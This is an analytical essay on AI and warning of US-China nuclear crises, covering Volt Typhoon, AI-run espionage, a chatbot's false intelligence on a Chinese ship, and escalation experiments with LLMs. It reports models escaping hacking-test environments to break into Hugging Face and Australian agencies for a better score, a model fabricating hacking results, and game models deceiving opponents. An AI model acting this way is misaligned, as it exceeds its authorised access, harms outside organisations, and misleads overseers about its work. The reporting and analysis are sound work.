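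Beijing denied any part in Volt Typhoon. In 2024 China's national computer virus response centre blamed a ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing a state-backed threat to win funding from Congress. But at a meeting with American officials in Geneva that December, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* notes that this startled Americans used to hearing denials.

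Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation nevertheless took them as a tacit admission. Other outlets were less careful. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* left the ambiguity out of its headline, and WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) reported that "a top Chinese leader" had admitted the attacks. A search program could retrieve all these articles as evidence, although they rely on one newspaper's account of one meeting.

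| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hackers were inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks | Official advisory |
| They worked for the Chinese state and were preparing for a crisis | Official judgement; Beijing denies it, and much of the intelligence is secret |
| Chinese officials indirectly admitted responsibility in Geneva | Unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper |

If the Geneva account is accurate, the remarks may have been a deliberate warning. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge the intrusions only if top leaders had ordered it. Beijing would then be using the access to deter the United States from helping Taiwan, and would have a reason to keep it for years without carrying out an attack.

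Volt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that China plans for a war with the United States, but weak evidence that one is about to start, because the hackers would be there in either case. Americans may discover an intrusion years after it began. Defenders also search harder in a crisis, so they are likely to find more old intrusions just when officials are most worried. A new attempt to shut down equipment would be much stronger evidence of imminent war than the discovery of an old foothold.

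U.S. officials cannot ignore Chinese footholds in American networks, because Beijing could use them in the first hours of a war. But if officials remove the footholds from several networks in one night, Chinese commanders might conclude that Washington is preparing to attack.

The intrusions have continued. Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that American authorities broke up a years-long campaign in August 2026. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that researchers in October described a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The operation had run for three years, and unnamed sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following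 US crackdown*, that it had also affected Energy Department facilities. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China built its hacking apparatus both for leverage in peacetime and for disruption in war. If they are right, the worked example's 20% chance of finding an intrusion in calm periods is probably too low.

### Intrusions run by AI

AI reduces the labour needed to produce such signals. In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not explain the attribution. The company confirmed a handful of successful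 intrusions. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Before AI agents, thirty simultaneous intrusions would have suggested that a government had assigned many people to the operation, which might have been a warning sign. Now a small team can run that many in an ordinary week. The group also relied mostly on publicly available tools, so investigators had less custom software to compare with earlier attacks.

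The effect on an assessment can be large. In the worked example, defenders find an intrusion 20% of the time in calm and 60% of the time before an attack. Those figures fit a world in which unrelated intrusions turn up 20% of the time and attack preparations independently add a 50% chance of finding one, since 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. If AI triples the number of unrelated intrusions, the figures become:

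- In calm: 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%
- Before an attack: 1 − (0.8³ × 0.5), or about 74%

The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, which lowers the probability of attack given all four signals from 42% to about 27%. The ratio would fall less if AI also made the attacker's preparations easier to spot. A system that still used last year's ratio would keep reporting 42%.

AI can also mislead the government that uses it. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The hackers using it had to check everything. If they failed to, Beijing might wrongly believe that it could disable an American network or that it had found evidence of American attack plans.

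On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the breaches reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, and Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) adds the Department of Agriculture. The work of the CIA and FBI makes spying the obvious explanation for those two breaches, but a government preparing for war would want the same information.

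### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described an "attacker" and an "adversary" and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which AI model was responsible.

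Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The models had left the test environment to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI found no sign of any goal beyond a good score.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake meant that they did. One model accidentally reached a security company that had no connection to the exercise, much as Acton feared malware might. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.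 Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

Governments have been among the victims. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for this and for how it handled the incident. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a state agency in New South Wales, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

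None of these incidents is known to have involved a military network, and China would have less reason than Australia, an American ally, to accept such an explanation. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as risks to Chinese infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. If an American model entered a Chinese military network during a Taiwan crisis, Washington could truthfully blame a company's test, but that explanation alone would be weak evidence, as Milley's assurances to Li were.

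### Attribution and the time available

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an intrusion. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Buchanan treat it as a process with several levels, from the technical details of what happened to who was behind it and why. AI has sped up the technical part. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the public did not learn who was responsible, or what the models were trying to do, until OpenAI explained.

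A crisis can distort how officials interpret an intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections, hackers entered a series of US military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. About three weeks later, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been coaching them.

| Incident | Time until attribution or disclosure |
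|---|---|
| Attacks on Ukrainian bank and government websites, 2022 | 3 days until the White House blamed Russia |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About a week after detection |
| US military computers, 1998 | About 3 weeks |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days until the FBI blamed North Korea |
| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | 75 days until Western governments blamed Russia |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 83 days from the intrusion until OpenAI notified the agency |

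These are mostly dates of public announcements, and governments often know more than they announce, and know it earlier. American agencies were already watching Russia closely in February 2022, which probably helped in the three-day case, and they also watch China closely. But an official in the Taiwan example has only the few hours between the intrusion and breakfast.

Waiting for certainty can also be a mistake. The Viasat attack cut off Ukrainian users about an hour before Russia invaded, and the formal attribution came only in the third month of the war. But the attackers had disrupted a network, which is a stronger sign of intent than access alone, and Russian troops were already massed on the border.

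American and Chinese experts have warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, fears that one side's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other side could mistake the response for an attack. Such a short deadline is plausible when an intruder is actively interfering with a network. If the intruder only has access, the time pressure comes mostly from the rest of the crisis, and officials may have time to ask the other government about the intrusion.

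To learn the intent behind an intrusion, officials would have to ask someone who knows it, and the information would have to reach them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

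## What reported military use of AI shows

The public also waited months to hear about an AI error that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US military officers received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. They began preparing to intercept it, but the operation was called off after officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

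The account rests on four anonymous sources. If they are right, American commanders began to act on a false fused assessment about China.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

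Commanders treated the analyst's report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The ship continued its voyage.

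CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (*Global Times*). The model, the prompt and the reason officials checked again remain unknown.

Press accounts also leave it unclear how the chatbot got the intercepts. If the analyst selected them and pasted them in, he or she had seen all the evidence but failed to check the answer against it. But the chatbot may have searched a classified database by itself, in which case it may have used intercepts that the analyst never read and may not have known to check.

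The kind of error is uncertain too. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion, which would be a hallucination. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) uses the word "misidentified", which could also mean that the chatbot misjudged something real. Vacuum pumps, high-strength steel and some electronics have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a manifest might well list them. The chatbot could also have linked this ship to an intercept about another one. Someone comparing the report with the manifest would notice an invented item, but might agree with a bad judgement about a vacuum pump.

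### Why the report was believable

The report had the same format as any other intelligence report, which Schuler suggests made the flawed analysis look conventional. That format is normally a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. Here AI had supplied both the conclusion and the format, so the format was not evidence that anyone had checked the report.

The mixture of sources may also have helped. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that intelligence services should keep their traditional discipline of checking information against several sources. This is sensible advice, but the false report already drew on both open sources and intercepts. To catch the error, an officer would have had to ask what each of them showed about the cargo before the chatbot combined them, not just whether both had been used.

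Events had also made the claim plausible. The United States was at war with Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear programme. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that American special operations forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized cargo on its way from China to Iran. An officer who remembered that report would have found another such shipment easier to believe.

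Even so, the claim needed strong evidence, because very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Chinese ship in 10,000 does, and that a chatbot flags 90% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A flagged ship would then have less than a 1% chance of carrying the parts, because there are so many more innocent ships to flag by mistake.

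The analyst presumably had some reason to look at this ship. If earlier evidence had already raised the probability to one in 100, the chatbot's answer would raise it to about 48%. But the 48% figure is right only if the earlier evidence was separate from what the chatbot used. If the same intercepts had made the analyst suspicious and then led the chatbot to its answer, the calculation would count them twice.

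### How close it came to war

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The *Global Times* attributed this remark to "CNN's sources", in the plural, which made it sound better supported than it was. Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction.

Past incidents suggest this is too strong. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks before inspectors in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The Hainan collision killed a Chinese pilot and also ended without further violence.

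A boarding in 2026 would have been riskier. The Americans were fighting a war nearby, and the Chinese navy has kept an escort force in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, so a Chinese warship might have been near enough to respond. A frightened crew might also have resisted. The most likely result would still have been a serious diplomatic crisis, but there would have been a small chance of shooting between two nuclear powers.

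After a boarding, Washington would also have had to explain its mistake to Beijing. Many Chinese officials remember the false accusation about the *Yinhe*'s cargo, and a second one might have looked to them like part of a pattern. They would have had little reason to believe that a chatbot had caused the error.

The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. The chatbot seems to have reduced the work involved. One analyst with a chatbot could produce a finished report that drew on several kinds of sources, a job that might otherwise have involved more people, each of whom could have noticed the error.

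### What the episode says about nuclear warning

The ship report resembles the fused assessment in the Taiwan example. Software combined different kinds of evidence and stated a conclusion in words. Whatever doubt there was about the cargo did not stop the preparations, and people began to act without having seen the underlying evidence. The case also supports Shanahan's warning that officials may not know when AI has shaped the information they receive.

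But the report was about a ship's cargo, not Chinese nuclear forces or an impending attack. The planned response was a boarding, which commanders could cancel until the last minute, and nothing suggests they feared losing their own weapons if they waited.

The claim about the cargo could also be proved true or false. Officials could recheck the evidence and find that it was wrong, and if they had not, the boarding party would have found out by opening the containers. A false judgement that Beijing intends to attack is harder to refute. The submarine would really be missing and the telephone unanswered, so an official who checked every fact in the assessment might find nothing wrong with it. The error would lie in the inference from those facts, which could not be checked by physical inspection.

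Whether the late check was a success depends on why it happened. If a rule required officials to re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, the system worked, though later than it should have. If somebody happened to have a doubt and followed it up, luck played a large part.

The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, which makes last-minute checks hard to rely on. Even if such checks caught nine in ten false reports, a high rate for officers in a hurry, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten false reports had led to an operation. Nobody outside the military knows the actual catch rate or the number of false reports. This episode became public because somebody caught the error and four people talked about it, whereas an error that nobody noticed would still be in the files as a fact.

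Biddle's better point is that people supervised the chatbot throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent the answer on, and commanders decided what to do with it. Human supervision prevented the boarding but didn't keep the false report from reaching commanders, perhaps partly because of automation bias.

### The senators' letter and the official response

Within days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, be given unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In the letter, they identified US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, as the source of the false report. If so, the report passed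 from a Pacific command to forces in the Middle East, and the people preparing the boarding may never have met the analyst.

The senators' letter cites press reports and adds no operational details, so it is not separate evidence that the episode took place. They wrote that strict standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no one has managed to keep human errors out of intelligence products. They also made a more practical request, for a search for other failures that the government had not disclosed. A count of those failures, together with the number of reports written with AI, would give the first idea of how unusual the ship report was.

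The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The memorandum's accompanying framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning the reader. Such a warning might have led someone to check the ship report earlier. But an analyst who had asked the question and forwarded the answer might not have thought the report was based "solely" on AI.

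Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN before it published. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had no immediate comment for The Straits Times.

The *Global Times* responded two days after CNN's story, and fairly mildly for a newspaper that is often harsh about the United States. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and that they could build these without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. But Shen and Tian were speaking as experts, not for Beijing.

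### Outdated data in the Minab strike

The senators also asked for an investigation into an American strike in Minab, Iran, that hit a school. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which did not show the school, to create the target coordinates, according to Air Force Times. A central question in the inquiries was whether a person had verified the target.

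Software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Air Force Times. The senators blamed an AI targeting platform that relied on old geographical data. But according to CNN's sources, the data were wrong before any software used them. A person working from the same database could have made the same mistake, but probably would not have produced such a long list of targets in a day.

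Shanahan put the responsibility on the command. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military now has software that produces more targets and too few specialists to check them.

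In a war over Taiwan, outdated data could lead to inadvertent escalation even if no chatbot invented anything. A database might still list a Chinese missile base as conventional after the PLA had moved nuclear-armed DF-26s into it.

### American tools in use

The best-documented American system for machine fusion is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 under Shanahan to find objects in drone video. The current system displays satellite images, radar data and other reports on one map and helps users choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion.

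There is good evidence that the US military uses Maven. An American official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. A study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people in one army corps could use Maven to do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Maven was helping select and rank targets in Iran.

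Maven's accuracy has varied with conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in that corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then. These figures measure object recognition and are weak evidence of the ability to judge intent.

GenAI.mil is a more general tool, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said that more than a million people had used the site by February 2026. At launch, it cleared GenAI.mil only for unclassified information, including some that is sensitive. So if the analyst's chatbot did use classified intercepts, either it was running on a more secure network or someone had entered classified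 information into a system not cleared for it.

Intelligence agencies were interested in such tools well before 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, although the government still had to accredit it. Primer AI listed two unnamed intelligence agencies as customers and advertised software that searched social media in 100 languages to "detect emerging signals of breaking events". This resembles the search for warning indicators, but a customer list does not show how analysts use the product or how much they trust it.

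Some AI tools have become hard to remove from military use. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's products within hours of declaring that the federal government would stop using them. A government that found a serious flaw in its AI during a crisis might likewise have to keep using the system for a while or manage without a tool its staff depended on.

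### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth published an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, meant to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another, Project Grant, is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic by applying pressure and measuring the results. The public description is too vague to tell whether software would judge how an adversary reacts to American moves, which would be close to the assessment of intent discussed here.

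Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By imperfect alignment he meant AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Officials defend the hurry by arguing that the United States might one day have to fight China and must not fall behind.

The argument for using AI to work faster is strongest for tasks such as tracking ships, where the slower side may lose. It is weaker for judging intent, because reaching a wrong conclusion sooner doesn't help a government.

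The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, under which military systems should be traceable, reliable and governable. But according to Schuler, CNN found that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures and had no common standard for verifying AI output. If officials learned about the chatbot only when they investigated the ship report, the report was not easily traceable.

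Nobody has shown that the strategy, which came out a few months before the ship episode, prompted the analyst to use a chatbot. Analysts already had access to such tools before then, and one facing a deadline could have tried a chatbot regardless of the strategy.

### What is known about Chinese systems

Evidence about the PLA's use of generative AI comes mostly from research papers, patents and purchasing documents. These documents show what Chinese officers and engineers want, and sometimes what they have built, but rarely what duty officers use.

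The best-known example is ChatBIT, a model designed to answer military questions and help with intelligence. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted it from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made freely available. They had trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. They did not disclose whether anyone had put it into service.

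Another proposal is closer to the fused assessment in the Taiwan example. *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application from a Chinese weapons research institute for a military language model trained on open sources, human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical intelligence. Such a model could draw on all of these in a single assessment of American intentions. The application shows that the institute had the idea and thought it worth protecting, but not that anyone has built the model.

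Purchasing documents are somewhat better evidence, since they usually mean that an office has a budget and a problem to solve. The Georgetown centre studied thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted AI for many purposes, including helping commanders make decisions and tracking ships. In 2025 Reuters found military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, but could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products.

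Confirmed uses tend to be less dramatic. In March 2025 the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command announced that it had installed a DeepSeek model to suggest treatments to doctors. This shows that parts of the PLA can run such models on their own computers, but not whether its intelligence officers rely on them.

| System | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Contracts, officials' statements and press reports | In use for targeting |
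| GenAI.mil | Pentagon announcements | In use for general work |
| The special operations analyst's chatbot | Four anonymous sources | Reported use for intelligence |
| Agent Network | US strategy | Stated ambition |
| ChatBIT | Research paper | Built; service use unknown |
| Chinese model trained on several kinds of intelligence | Patent application | Proposal |
| PLA systems using DeepSeek | Tenders | Requested; delivery often unconfirmed |
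| DeepSeek at a PLA hospital | Hospital announcement | In use for medical advice |

There is even less public evidence about early warning. Saalman's survey covers AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, but this may be an older kind of AI that classifies radar signals. Neither ChatBIT nor the patent application shows that a language model is helping the PLA decide whether an American attack is coming.

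Outsiders can also learn a good deal about American forces without secret intelligence. During the Iran war, private Chinese companies used AI to find American troop and equipment movements in satellite images and other open data, then published the results on social media and sold them. In response, Washington asked for a halt to the distribution of satellite images, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Schuler reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had stopped a user linked to Iran who was using its Claude models to build a similar tool for tracking American naval forces.

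In a Taiwan crisis, PLA analysts could receive reports of the same American ship movement from their own satellites, a Chinese company and social media posts that repeat the company's findings. The company has commercial reasons to make its findings sound important. PLA software might also count the company's report and the posts as separate evidence.

No Chinese equivalent of the ship episode is known, but that is weak evidence that the PLA is more careful. The American error became public because four people spoke to reporters and CNN could publish what they said. A Chinese analyst whose chatbot had misidentified an American ship's cargo would take a far greater risk by telling a journalist, and Chinese censors could keep the story out of the domestic press.

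## What experiments on AI models show

Outsiders cannot inspect the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, but researchers can test similar models in many simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models lead simulated nations. The models escalated suddenly, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear strikes. Later studies are larger and more careful, but most still ask a model what it would do in a crisis, and very few ask it to work out what is happening.

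### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the newer games, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash compete as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

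A turn has three steps:

1. The model assesses the situation, including whether the opponent's past actions matched its words.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move and says how confident it is.
3. It announces what it intends to do, then separately chooses what it will actually do.

Both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's announcement or action until the turn is over. They choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

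| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Actions that roughly matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

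Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. His count includes every action at or above that level, and two of the higher options are only threats, so the share of games in which a nuclear weapon exploded may be a little lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

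GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games and lost every game against the other two models. It reached that level in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of them.

### How the models read words that did not match actions

Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, and major deceptions stayed on the record longer. The models used this history, but it misled them at some of the most important moments.

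Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake. In the middle of the escalation scale, where the options include a nuclear test and a first limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Claude's private notes suggest it did this deliberately, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own escalation.

GPT-5.2 often threatened stronger action than it took, and Gemini came to treat its threats as bluffs. On the last turn of two games with deadlines, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a nuclear strike, and GPT-5.2's attack then ended the game. In one of them, Gemini had even written that the "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. An analyst who has counted Beijing's hundreds of "serious warnings" about American ships could make the same mistake, because past empty threats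 are a poor guide once the other side's situation has changed.

The table makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. At the bottom of Payne's scale, fewer than 50 points separate a formal protest from a raid across the border, so a forecast of a protest would still count as accurate if a raid followed instead.

The accidents come closest to the problem in the Taiwan example, because the observer sees an act with two possible causes. Each time a state took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. There were 46 such accidents, and only the state whose action was replaced knew about it. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents, but none ever did. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression and attributed them to the other leader's character.

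The models had reason to consider accidents. By a rough count from Payne's figures, states went well beyond their announcements about 105 times, so 46 accidents could explain a large share of these cases. But Payne only quotes examples of the misreadings and does not count how often a model considered an accident and rejected that explanation. In one game against Gemini, Claude reasoned more carefully. It wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it chose to de-escalate.

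One of Payne's scenarios gives the models something much like a finished fused assessment. The prompt says that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike, and that hesitation means annihilation. Both sides get this warning, although neither has decided anything yet. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude noticed that a different part of its briefing described the intelligence on its opponent as having "significant gaps", and it began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Two games are far too few to rank the models, but they suggest that a model's reaction to such a warning may depend on whether it checks how good the intelligence is.

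### What the critics get right

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published on War on the Rocks, that treating games between models as war games is a category error, because war games exist to study human judgement under pressure and a game without people produces data about software. They also think the escalation was predictable, since models learn from writing that dwells on threats and resolve. Governments make this worse by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts seldom appear in print.

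The first objection is sound if the aim is to predict what a president would do. Payne largely accepts it and presents his results as a study of how the models reason. But researchers studying machine fusion need to know the software's own tendencies, because an official may read an assessment that the software wrote.

The second objection makes the finding more worrying, because the same bias could affect how a model interprets the loss of a submarine. But GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game and behaved very differently when it faced a deadline, so training cannot be the whole explanation.

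The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the models' escalation. Each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and territory decides who wins. A concession is therefore usually a losing move, and the models never used any of the eight kinds available to them, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. A model that escalates to win such a game might still interpret a sonar log soberly.

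Leo Keay, who builds on the King's College work, agrees that abstract games offer limited insight into real crises. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes using a model to simulate a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reports that his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. However, he also gave the model doctrine, historical cases and insights from war games. If those insights resembled what his human players already believed, the similar conclusions are weaker confirmation than they seem. His project also explores how a war might escalate once it has begun, so it offers little evidence about whether a model could tell that one was coming.

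### The same question, asked five times

Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) showed that rewording a military crisis prompt, or just running it again, could change a model's decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested for this on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, producing about 380,000 responses.

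In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

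All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Google's Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek was the least consistent, at 25%. On about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

These figures may be less bad than they sound. The researchers ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to their answers, and five matching answers are a demanding test. A model that favours one option 85% of the time will give the same answer five times in a row only about 44% of the time. A person torn between two options might also waver if asked afresh five times. But an official who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that another run might have recommended something else. A model that reported "85% for this, 15% for that" would be more useful, but a multiple-choice answer leaves out that information.

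Consistency also doesn't prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

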